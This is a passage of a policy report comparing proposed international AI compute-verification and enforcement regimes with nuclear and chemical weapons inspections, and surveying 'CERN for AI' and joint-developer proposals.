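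| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors estimate the total work done and rerun part of what the operator declared | Can be added to existing chips, but the analysis needs development | Operators may design fake work that passes the test |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Ready | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistencies | Ready | People may lie well |
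| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepts and hacking | In use | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

The three methods that need no new technology all depend on people revealing what they know or on intelligence agencies happening to find evidence. The three technical methods could provide much stronger evidence, but Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could evade them until researchers make substantial progress.

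Much of the difficulty is that each side would have to trust equipment made by the other. Nvidia is an American company, so Chinese inspectors would have to believe that Washington had not arranged a way around the security features in its chips. American companies would be just as wary of a Chinese-made device that reads the traffic in their data centres. Baker and colleagues therefore want both sides to vet the devices. They also want small computing clusters that both sides physically guard, where inspectors can analyse sensitive data without taking it away.

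Technical methods such as power metering would have to be very accurate. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s and the operator's declared work accounts for 98% of the computing estimated from power meters. The missing 2% could be measurement error, or it could be 2,000 chips on a secret training run. At half their maximum speed, those chips would perform 10^24 FLOP in under twelve days.

Nuclear inspectors cannot detect by measurement alone whether enough plutonium for a bomb is missing from a large plant. If a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, ten times what the IAEA calls a significant quantity. The IAEA therefore also uses cameras, seals and frequent inspections. AI inspectors have the same problem and would have to combine methods too.

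The better technical methods may take years. In 2024, Onni Aarne and others at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that mechanisms built into the chip would take two to five years to develop if they had to withstand a capable state that cheats covertly but fears getting caught, and only months if they could be less secure. Scher and colleagues, who cite this estimate, knew of no significant progress in the year after it, so they would restart the count from late 2025. Fitting the mechanisms to existing chips might take another year or two. No government or company seems to have published a full trial in a working frontier data centre in 2026.

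Until then, inspectors would have to use cruder methods. Switching chips off and sealing them is the most reliable, and anyone can check that it has been done. Replacing the fast cables between chips with slow ones is less costly. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange results, while chips that answer customers' questions exchange much less, so slow cables hamper training but still allow chips to answer questions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this works with the algorithms of 2025. Better methods for training over slow connections would weaken it, so their draft would ban research on such methods. Switching chips off or slowing their connections can stop training, but neither lets inspectors distinguish an approved training run from a forbidden one, so both suit a complete halt better than a supervised continuation.

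The two groups also target computations of different sizes. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for computations that use thousands of chips over several months. Even 2,000 H100s running for two months at half speed would perform about 5 × 10^24 operations, five times the limit in the draft agreement. So the methods could work as intended and still miss a run that the agreement forbids.

Scher and colleagues support their plan with Baker's paper and with *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin School by Ben Harack, Robert Trager and many others. The three teams overlap. Aaron Scher is also an author of the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage worked on both that report and Baker's paper, so any agreement between the teams is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

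### How often inspectors would have to look

The IAEA's method of setting inspection intervals needs only two numbers for AI, the size of the forbidden training run and the speed of the chips. An H100 reaches its 10^15 operations a second only under good conditions, and chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data. Assume that they achieve 50% of their maximum. Sixteen of them then perform

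16 × 10^15 × 0.5 = 8 × 10^15 operations a second.

Sixteen chips with a combined speed of 8 × 10^15 FLOP per second take about two weeks to perform 10^22 FLOP and about four years to perform 10^24. A cluster of 1,600 of these chips reaches 10^24 in about two weeks. The time for *N* chips to reach 10^24 FLOP is about 23,000/*N* days.

If inspectors visit at half that interval, governments have the other half in which to respond before the run finishes.

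| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Inspection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | Every two years |
| 100 | 8 months | Every four months |
| 1,600 | 2 weeks | Every week |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | Continuous |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | Continuous, with the power to stop a run at once |

Scher and colleagues get half these times because they assume a less precise number format, which the chips process about twice as fast. A cautious inspectorate would plan for the shorter times. Even at the slower speed, if inspectors visited monthly, to match the IAEA's deadline for highly enriched uranium, the interval between visits would be shorter than the run only for clusters of fewer than about 770 chips. A host has 24 hours to admit a challenge inspection, which is more than four times as long as the largest cluster needs to complete the run.

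Visits at random times would make cheating harder to plan. If inspectors visit a 1,600-chip site once every three weeks on average, they catch a two-week run about half the time. To catch it nine times out of ten, they must visit about every six days on average. In the earlier example of a race between two developers, which used invented payoffs, a detection rate of about half made secret racing unattractive when the prize for undetected cheating was 4, and a rate of nine in ten did so when the prize was 12.

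This calculation assumes that inspectors who arrive during a forbidden run will recognise it, but they might not. An inspector who comes a month late can still find that uranium is missing from a store, but a cluster looks the same after a forbidden run as it did before. An operator can also pause a run, save it to a drive and resume once the inspectors have gone. Inspectors therefore need tamper-resistant recorders that run all the time. If the recorders are good, inspectors visit to check that nobody has interfered with them.

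The number of inspectors needed depends heavily on these recorders. In an invented example, 50 of 500 declared sites have at least 10,000 chips and the other 450 have around 1,600 each. Without trusted recorders, two inspectors would have to be on duty at every large site at all hours. Each round-the-clock post takes about five people, so the large sites would need about 500 inspectors. Two inspectors would also spend a day each week at every smaller site, for a total of 46,800 working days a year. If each inspector manages 100 days on site a year, about twice the IAEA average, the smaller sites would need another 468 inspectors.

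The total is close to 1,000 inspectors, more than three times as many as the IAEA has. At the IAEA's ratio of verification budget to inspectors, they would cost around €550 million a year, about the price of 20,000 H100s in 2025. That is a small sum compared with the size of the industry they would be inspecting. It may be harder to find 1,000 people who understand AI clusters and don't already work for the companies they would inspect than to fund them.

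With recorders that both powers trust, pairs of inspectors could visit each of the 500 sites once a month, which would take about 120 inspectors. If states instead left their smaller clusters spread over 4,500 sites, weekly visits would take about 4,700 inspectors. Concentrating the chips at fewer sites therefore matters nearly as much as the technology for monitoring them.

A state could also try to stay below the monitoring threshold. A hundred separate clusters of sixteen chips would cost about $50 million and together match the computing power of the 1,600-chip cluster. The draft forbids states to link or rotate such clusters to avoid monitoring, but it requires only "reasonable efforts" to track the sale of loose chips. For now, slow connections between the clusters would make joint training inefficient. Inspectors could rely less on this inefficiency each year if research on distributed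 training continued.

### Where the comparison with uranium fails

Chips are in some ways easier to control than uranium. Many countries mine uranium, while the most advanced chips come from a handful of factories. Uranium also keeps practically forever, whereas companies normally replace AI chips after a few years. A hidden stock of chips therefore falls behind the frontier, although it can still do everything it could when new.

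But a dangerous model also requires algorithms, which inspectors cannot count. One could reply that nuclear weapons require knowledge too. Physicists have understood their basic design for decades, and safeguards work because nobody can build one without fissile material. On this view, chips are the equivalent of fissile material, and it matters little who knows the algorithms.

The reply is reasonable but incomplete. Physics sets a minimum on how much uranium a bomb needs, but nobody knows of a comparable minimum for the computing that a dangerous model needs. If better algorithms keep cutting the requirement by two-thirds a year, safe inspection intervals will shrink at the same rate. A cluster of 1,600 chips that needs two weeks today would need less than five days after one year and about a day and a half after two. After four years, the sixteen chips that anyone may keep unmonitored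 could do in 18 days what takes them four years now. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

The first of their three replies is their ban on research, which also covers the design of better AI chips. Such a ban has some precedent in American law, which since 1946 has treated nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment it is created. But courts have never fully tested that law against the constitutional right to free speech. In 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. A ban on publishing mathematics useful for AI would meet at least as much resistance.

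The second reply is to lower the limits as algorithms improve. In the draft, the technical body's director-general can do this immediately in an emergency, but the council must agree for the change to last beyond thirty days. This keeps the rules up to date, but each reduction brings more and smaller clusters under inspection, which are the hardest to find.

The third is to watch for progress that happens anyway. The technical body would test models from approved medium-sized runs, and if they became more capable for the same amount of computing, it would know that somebody had found better methods. This is the most practical of the three because it relies on inspections that would happen regardless, but it would miss discoveries that a state kept out of approved runs. Together, the three measures could slow the erosion of the limits, perhaps by years, but an inspectorate that counts chips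 would still become less effective for as long as the research continued.

Inspectors cannot use seals to prove that no copy of a model's weights exists. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fits on a drive the size of a phone. By the middle of 2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 FLOP limit, and the weights of many such models were free to download. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can get these back. They would let people keep using them and forbid only large modifications, which they define as further training above 10^23 FLOP. But someone with sixteen unmonitored chips could exceed that limit in less than five months, so the size of cluster that people may keep without monitoring looks too large for existing models.

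The draft assumes that running existing models is fairly safe. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up AI research much, so inspectors could concentrate on new training. That assumption now looks weak, because by May 2026, according to Anthropic, its models were writing most of the company's new code. If a model can do useful AI research, inspectors also need to know what its users are asking it to do. Checking this is harder and much more intrusive than checking whether chips are being used for training. Some monitoring is possible, since AI companies already scan conversations for attempts to make biological weapons, but Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether this catches everything. They conclude that a halt has to begin before anyone trains a dangerous system. An inspectorate that starts late could still prevent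 new models from being trained, but it would have much less control over existing ones.

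## What happens when a state cheats or refuses inspectors

When inspectors detect a forbidden training run, someone must still declare that the state has broken the rules, and someone must make the state stop. The IAEA detects and declares violations but does not stop them, though people often credit it with all three.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) look for violations with help from members' intelligence agencies. The IAEA's 35-state board of governors then decides by majority vote whether a state is in "non-compliance", and no state has a veto. The board can report the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of the council's five permanent members can veto the response. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the chemical weapons ban that took effect in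 1997, divides the work in much the same way.

| Task | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | IAEA inspectors and national intelligence | OPCW inspectors and national intelligence | A technical body, plus American and Chinese intelligence |
| Declaring | IAEA board, by majority | OPCW members, by two-thirds if they can't reach consensus | A council of the United States and China, unanimously |
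| Stopping | Security Council, or states acting alone | Security Council, or states acting alone | The same two-member council, or any member acting alone |
| Where a veto applies | Stopping | Stopping | Declaring and stopping |

Under the draft, either founder, the United States or China, could block a finding that a state had broken the rules, including a finding about its own conduct. No state has that power at the IAEA. China can keep the Security Council from punishing Iran, but it could not keep the IAEA's board from declaring that Iran had broken the rules.

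### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq accepted full IAEA safeguards, and inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites in the 1980s. During those years it worked on a bomb in secret, partly in other buildings at a research centre they were inspecting. The inspectors discovered the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council ordered it to let them go anywhere. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which strengthened its inspection powers.

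Iraq then obstructed the UN commission overseeing its disarmament. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days, and inspectors did not return for almost four years. When they did, they found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. The United States invaded in March 2003 anyway, and its own search teams later concluded that the programme had ended in 1991.

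North Korea's cheating was discovered much earlier. In 1992 the IAEA's measurements showed that the country had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. North Korea refused a special inspection in February 1993, and the IAEA's board reported the refusal to the Security Council in April. The council only called on North Korea to comply. A deal with the United States froze the country's plutonium production from 1994 until 2002, when the deal collapsed and North Korea expelled the inspectors. It left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006. The council imposed sanctions after the test, but North Korea kept building bombs.

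Iran's secret enrichment work became public in 2002, and the IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council in 2006. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) recounts what followed. The council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities and imposed a series of sanctions when it did not comply. Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in a 2015 deal that suspended those sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year.

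The second crisis has gone worse for the inspectors. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance because it had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined. Later that month Iran suspended cooperation with the agency under a law its parliament had passed, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). A second war began on 28 February 2026.

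Reporting Iran to the UN Security Council required a separate resolution, which the IAEA board passed on 9 September 2026, almost fifteen months after the finding. Twenty-three states voted for it, eight abstained, and Russia, China and Niger voted against. Since Russia and China can veto any new sanctions, Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The IAEA had followed much the same procedure in 2006, but Russia and China supported that referral and the sanctions that followed.

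Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September, but not the bombed sites. They cannot account for 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. On 15 November, deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi ruled out access until the war ends for good and Tehran's conditions are met, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Two weeks later, Iran's nuclear chief said the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

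The IAEA concedes in its latest report that it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (2026). This does not prove that Iran is building a bomb. Similarly, if an AI inspectorate were locked out of a data centre, governments would have to decide what to do without knowing whether a training run was under way.

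The 2015 Iran nuclear deal included a way around the veto. If one of its members complained, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended, so a veto would bring the sanctions back instead of blocking them. Britain, France and Germany used this clause in August 2025, and the sanctions returned the following month, but Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. Kossaify (2026) reports in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* that the UN's sanctions committee was at a standstill a year later. A voting rule like this can restore the legal duty to apply sanctions, but it can't make a great power apply them.

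### Syria, Russia and the inspection nobody requests

Syria joined the chemical weapons ban in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and gave up a declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes. Chemical attacks continued. Joint investigators from the UN and the OPCW, the body that oversees the ban, blamed the government for several of them, but their mandate ended after Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017. OPCW members responded in 2018 by voting to let the organisation's own staff identify the perpetrators.

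This avoided the veto on declaring a violation, but a veto could still block action to stop it. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* that the Security Council blocked anything stricter because Russia supported Syria. Inspectors gained much freer access only after the government fell in December 2024.

Russia itself has faced even weaker consequences. In May 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops and imposed sanctions. The OPCW opened no formal investigation into who was responsible. At Ukraine's request, its experts later confirmed that samples from the front contained a riot-control gas that the convention forbids in war, but their task did not include identifying who had used it. Russia had already lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council in a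 November 2023 vote, but it remains a member of the organisation.

Any member of the OPCW that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site in that member's territory, with as little as 12 hours' notice to the host. The executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. But no member appears to have requested one since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Britain did not request one in 2018, after it blamed Russia for poisoning a former spy with a nerve agent in Salisbury.

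States have good reasons for this reluctance. The accuser may have to reveal how it got its information, the accused may demand an inspection in return, and a team that finds nothing will seem to clear the accused. The host can also keep inspectors out of the disputed area for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country, which may be long enough to remove the evidence.

Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and their 24-hour deadline for access is a clear improvement. But the convention lets an inspection go ahead unless a large majority objects, whereas their draft requires both the United States and China to agree. States rarely request inspections even under the convention's rule, so they would probably request fewer under the stricter one. An AI agreement should keep the convention's rule and schedule some short-notice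 inspections at random, so that a visit does not amount to an accusation.

### Whether these cases rule out an "IAEA for AI"

Wasil argues that anyone who proposes an IAEA for AI has to account for this record. Inspectorates cannot punish anyone, so enforcement depends on what the most powerful states want, and that changes. The United States abandoned the Iran deal after a change of president, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. Wasil still values inspection because it gives governments information they need, and a trusted body's reports and briefings can be essential in a crisis such as the investigations of Iran in the 2000s. Wasil's answer to weak enforcement is an agreement that would only have to last until a joint laboratory learned how to build advanced AI safely, which Wasil suggests might take 10, 30 or 50 years.

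Nuclear agreements have held for years before failing. The freeze in North Korea lasted eight years, and Iran kept to the main limits of its deal for about three. Amodei thinks even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk from AI, so an agreement that eventually fails could still be worth having. But an AI slowdown could end more abruptly. North Korea took nearly four years to go from expelling inspectors to testing a bomb, whereas a leading AI country would still have its data centres and researchers and could start training the same week.

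Afina and Lewis (2023) of Chatham House, a London research institute, raise a more basic objection in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*. They argue that the nuclear model does not transfer to AI at all. A nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of either. AI is mostly software with countless ordinary uses, and anyone can copy an open model. They also wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence that AI poses a catastrophic risk, whereas Hiroshima and Nagasaki had left no doubt about nuclear weapons. They would prefer a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines before sale, and an international panel that gathers evidence, as the UN's climate panel does.

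MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, concedes the point about software in its *Summary* of the draft agreement. It therefore wants to control chips, which pass through a few companies before reaching a data centre. Controlling chips is a good answer for large training runs, but it does not cover open models or better algorithms, so Afina and Lewis are right about part of the problem. Their alternatives don't solve it either, because a regulator that approves products, like the standards body that Hassabis proposed, would act only after a developer had trained the model.

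Their claim about evidence dates from June 2023, and opinion has moved since. In the autumn of 2026, about 400 scientists and the leaders of twenty countries asked for international oversight of frontier AI. The request doesn't prove that there is a catastrophic risk, and nothing has yet settled the question as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. But Wasil observes that states had to agree about the danger before they could create the IAEA, and such agreement now seems closer than it did when either article appeared.

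Afina and Lewis rate the IAEA itself more highly than its critics do, calling its safeguards extraordinarily successful apart from Iraq in the late 1980s. They credit it with helping to reverse every violation it found, including "thus far in Iran", except North Korea's. Later events have undermined their judgement about Iran. Still, North Korea is the only state to have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, broken it and built a bomb. Inspection probably deterred others, especially when the great powers agreed about the suspect. An AI inspectorate could rarely rely on such agreement, because its main suspects would be two of the great powers.

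### From questions to airstrikes

Scher and colleagues try to make up for weak enforcement by writing an enforcement procedure into the agreement. A member that suspects another of cheating first asks it for an explanation. The suspected member has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation does not satisfy the accuser, the council can gather documents, hold closed technical sessions or order a challenge inspection.

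If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up chips or call for sanctions. From the start, states outside the agreement face export controls on chips and chipmaking machines. The treaty draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website has nearly the same steps, and under it members would by default refuse any sale of AI chips to a non-member.

The draft calls the last step Protective Actions. When there is credible evidence that any state or group is developing superintelligence, or is about to, a member may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize its chips or destroy its facilities by military force. The member must first try trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, unless there is no time. It must also publish its reasons, keep harm to civilians low where practical, and stop once the threat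 has ended. It may not take territory or try to change the government. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews each action afterwards.

A member may leave on 12 months' notice, but it must first ship its large chip clusters abroad or disable them, and it remains subject to Protective Actions. This closes a gap in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires only three months' notice and lets the departing state keep what it has built. North Korea gave one day's notice in 2003, on the grounds that it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993. It would surely have ignored a duty to dismantle its reactor too, so the clause mainly gives other states a legal reason to act quickly.

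The argument for spelling this out is that states will use force against a threat they consider grave enough, whatever a treaty says. Scher and colleagues point to the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the June 2025 strikes on its nuclear sites. If force is likely anyway, a treaty can at least define when it is acceptable and limit its aims. A government tempted to cheat would also know in advance what it risks, and a state that expects a strike on its data centres may be less likely to mistake one for the start of an invasion.

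### Objections to Protective Actions

The promise not to retaliate binds only members, and a member under attack may quit. If the target has nuclear weapons, or an ally that does, even a narrow strike could start a much larger war.

The legal basis for using force is also weaker than the draft suggests. The draft relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack. Israel claimed self-defence when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. Members could waive their own right to object, but not that of a state outside the agreement.

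Force can also make inspection harder. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), the attacks prevented the visit, and the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is. Some historians think the Osirak raid drove Iraq to commit more fully to a bomb and hide the work better.

IAEA director general Rafael Grossi told the Security Council in October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged Iranian sites since June 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. So the strikes seem to have stopped work at the damaged plants while leaving a stock of uranium that nobody can account for. Bombing a data centre could have a similar result. It would destroy the chips, which are slow to replace, but a copy of the model's weights on a drive elsewhere would survive. A strike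 during a training run would therefore accomplish much more than one after it.

That puts pressure on governments to act before they are certain, which makes false alarms dangerous. Suppose inspectors check 500 sites every month and wrongly report a violation once in every thousand checks. They would raise six false alarms a year. If one state cheats each year and inspectors catch it nine times out of ten, only about 13% of alarms are real. Among alarms confirmed by a second check with the same error rates, about 99% would be real, provided the two checks' errors are independent. These numbers are invented, but the problem is realistic. No government should bomb a site because of a single alarm, yet a fast training run may not leave time for a second check. The invasion of Iraq also shows that a government can be wrong even when it has time and inspectors on the ground who doubt its claims.

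The draft does little to restrain a reckless attacker. The council judges whether a strike was necessary only after it has happened, and according to MIRI it decides by unanimous consent. If the United States bombed a data centre by mistake, the council could not criticise the strike without American agreement. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version is better here because a majority of its fifteen-member council could find against the attacker, though again only after the strike.

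These problems are worst when the cheater is the United States or China. Neither is likely to bomb the other's data centres, and either could block council sanctions against itself. The realistic penalty is that the other side resumes development. That can deter cheating if both sides fear a race, as in the assurance game, but it does little to deter a government that thinks it would win one.

Scher and colleagues mention some options that might work better between equals, though their draft does not include them. The two powers could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, or put important data centres in third countries that could seize them. They could also build new chips with locks that require regular approval from several states, so that a country's chips would soon stop working if it left the agreement.

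Locks that disable chips when a licence expires look like the most promising response. A cheating state could not veto the expiry as it could a resolution, and the response would involve no missiles. But the locks would be hard to negotiate because each government would be giving its rival power over part of its economy, and a design flaw might give hackers the same power. No lock yet exists that could withstand a determined state, and existing chips would not have them. China would also have to build the locks into the chips it makes itself.

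### How much warning governments would get

Nuclear negotiators have usually had time to move slowly. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough enriched uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months before the deal. Turning that uranium into a usable weapon would have taken longer still. Iran's secret plants were exposed in 2002, and the UN did not impose its first sanctions until December 2006, more than four years later.

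Governments would have much less time to respond to an AI violation under the draft's limits. A cluster of 1,600 H100s would reach the 10^24 limit in about two weeks, so weekly visits would leave at least a week to respond. Allowing five days for an explanation and 24 hours for access to a suspected site would take six of those days, leaving as little as one day for the council to meet, inspectors to examine the chips and somebody to act. The same cluster could complete the run about thirty times in the period between the IAEA board finding Iran in non-compliance and reporting it.

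A hidden cluster of more than about 3,800 chips would finish the run in less than six days, so it could be done before inspectors arrived even if another state became suspicious on the first day. At declared sites, inspectors would already be present and could order a pause, but the state could refuse to obey. A government that expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 chips would pass the limit in under six hours.

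A state that passes the limit has not necessarily built a dangerous system. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing such a system requires. According to MIRI, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations by 2025, and none of them caused a catastrophe. The real breakout time depends on how much more computing a dangerous system requires than the limit allows. The table shows how long a state would need if it started from scratch, again assuming that its chips run at half their maximum speed.

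| Operations needed for a dangerous system | With 10,000 H100s | With 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2.3 days | 5.6 hours |
| 10^25 | 23 days | 2.3 days |
| 10^26 | 7.6 months | 23 days |
| 10^27 | 6.3 years | 7.6 months |

Even if a state seized a very large data centre, the world would have more than seven months to react if the bottom row is right, a range nuclear diplomats are used to, but little more than a long weekend if the second row is right. Better algorithms would shorten these times for every state. If they kept cutting the required computing by two-thirds each year, the 7.6 months would shrink to less than nine days after three years. The times are also counted from the start of the run, and a secret run may be well advanced before anyone notices it.

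The procedures should therefore depend on the size of the cluster. Allowing five days for an explanation is reasonable when the suspects have a few hundred chips. For the largest sites, the response has to be automatic and agreed in advance. If the monitoring equipment stops transmitting or inspectors lose access, the operator should have to cut the power to the chips within hours, before any investigation. A mistaken shutdown would be expensive, but the operator could switch the chips back on the next day, so a shutdown can be justified on weaker evidence than an airstrike, which nobody can undo. This rule would not stop a government that had decided to break the limits openly, but a refusal to cut the power would make its intentions clear early.

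The surest way to gain time against such a government is to leave it fewer chips to seize. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. That would be more warning than nuclear inspectors have ever had. They decided against this option because people would lose existing AI services, and because they were optimistic that good monitoring and firm enforcement would be enough. The record of the IAEA and the OPCW gives some support to their optimism about monitoring but very little to their optimism about enforcement. Governments that share their fears but are not willing to dismantle all their chips should at least consider capping the number in any one country.

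## Designing a joint project with a monopoly on frontier development

A joint project with a monopoly would take frontier AI away from the companies and governments that might race, whereas an inspectorate would leave it with them. Member governments would forbid anyone outside the project to train comparable systems. Supporters often call this a "CERN for AI", but the phrase also has other meanings. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the phrase.

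### Four meanings of "CERN for AI"

Some researchers use "CERN for AI" to mean a public laboratory that does open science. Cairne, a confederation of European AI laboratories, wants to copy the features that it thinks made CERN succeed. These include a founding treaty, stable public funding, and independence from industry and individual governments, according to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*.

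Others mean an institute for safety research. Ho and colleagues call this an AI Safety Project and list it separately from an institution that would give countries access to frontier AI. Companies would still build the models and could decide whether to let the institute examine them.

In European politics, "CERN for AI" usually means a competitor to the American and Chinese companies. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for a CERN for AI. The think tank Centre for Future Generations proposes a budget of €35 billion over three years in its blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*. A Commission spokeswoman told Swissinfo that the reference to CERN is symbolic and does not imply a role for Switzerland, where CERN has its headquarters.

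Finally, the phrase can mean the world's only frontier developer. Only this version could slow development. A public laboratory or a safety institute might make AI safer, but companies could keep developing it just as fast. A European competitor would add another developer to the race.

### Three plans for a sole developer

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the strictest plan. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Only the consortium could train models using more than 10^24 FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues later chose for their halt. Member states would order cloud-computing companies to block larger runs and would check that other members did the same. They would also deny AI chips to states that stayed out or broke the rules.

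MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, the best available in 2023, and redesign them until its scientists could understand them and prove them safe. It would then make them slightly more capable and repeat the process. If the scientists could not prove a model was safe, MAGIC would stop and wait for new evidence. Its first products would probably be scientific tools like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, because MAGIC could share their results with every member at almost no cost.

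Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little evidence so far for safer designs of this kind. Nobody has come close to proving that a general-purpose model is safe, so MAGIC might wait a very long time before building anything better than existing models. Taken literally, the plan comes close to halting frontier development while research continues.

*My recent lecture at Berkeley*, by former OpenAI employee Miles Brundage, proposes a more gradual merger. A growing coalition of companies and countries would pool their civilian AI work. They would start by securing chips and data centres well enough that even a hostile state could not steal model weights. They would then test each other's models, share safety research and agree on how much risk to accept before each increase in capability. They would wait until these measures were in place before combining their computing power and methods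 to build systems far more intelligent than people. Finally, they would distribute weaker versions around the world.

No company would have to risk much at the start. One could commit 1% of its computing power to the project, a rival could match it, the first could raise its share to 3%, and so on. Companies could also sign pledges that bind them only once enough others have signed. Such steps suit an assurance game, in which each developer would hold back if it trusted the others to do the same. But at first nothing would stop outsiders from training frontier models. Brundage expects the project to become dominant mainly by pulling far ahead of them.

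Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) has the most detailed plan, though Forethought calls it work in progress. It names the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the consortium that ran the first global satellite network. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are home to essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan would not be a founder, because its absence might make China more willing to join later.

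Members would invest in the project and agree not to train frontier models outside it. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. A member could exceed it only with the project's approval and with oversight to confirm that the new model could not do much to automate AI research.

The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs 3 to 10 times larger than would otherwise happen. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding states. To stop the United States from taking over the project, the leaders of every founding state would have access to shut-off switches in the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights so that nobody could read them without the consent of two-thirds of the founding states.

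Cryptographers have known how to split a key this way since 1979. With nine founders, the key would be the value of a degree-five polynomial at zero, and each founder would hold the polynomial's value at a different point. Any six of these values determine the polynomial and therefore the key, while five leave every possible key equally likely. The United States would need five partners to unlock the weights, and any four founders could block access by refusing.

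However, splitting the key protects the weights only in storage. Chips must decrypt them to train or run the model, and a government that seized a data centre at that moment might be able to copy them. Some chips have protected areas that are harder to steal from, but Brundage notes that a full-size model does not fit in them. Until better chips exist, the founders would have to rely more on the shut-off switches than on the split key.

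### A joint developer without a monopoly

Governments can also pool their resources without asking anyone else to stop. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes this for "bridge powers", mid-sized economies that cannot reach the frontier alone. It puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing power at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. Countries that rely on American or Chinese models risk losing access to them, but could fall behind if they avoid them.

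The bridge powers do have some advantages. Of the 100 most cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The EU plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. The blueprint projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, which is too much for most of these countries alone but not for a group.

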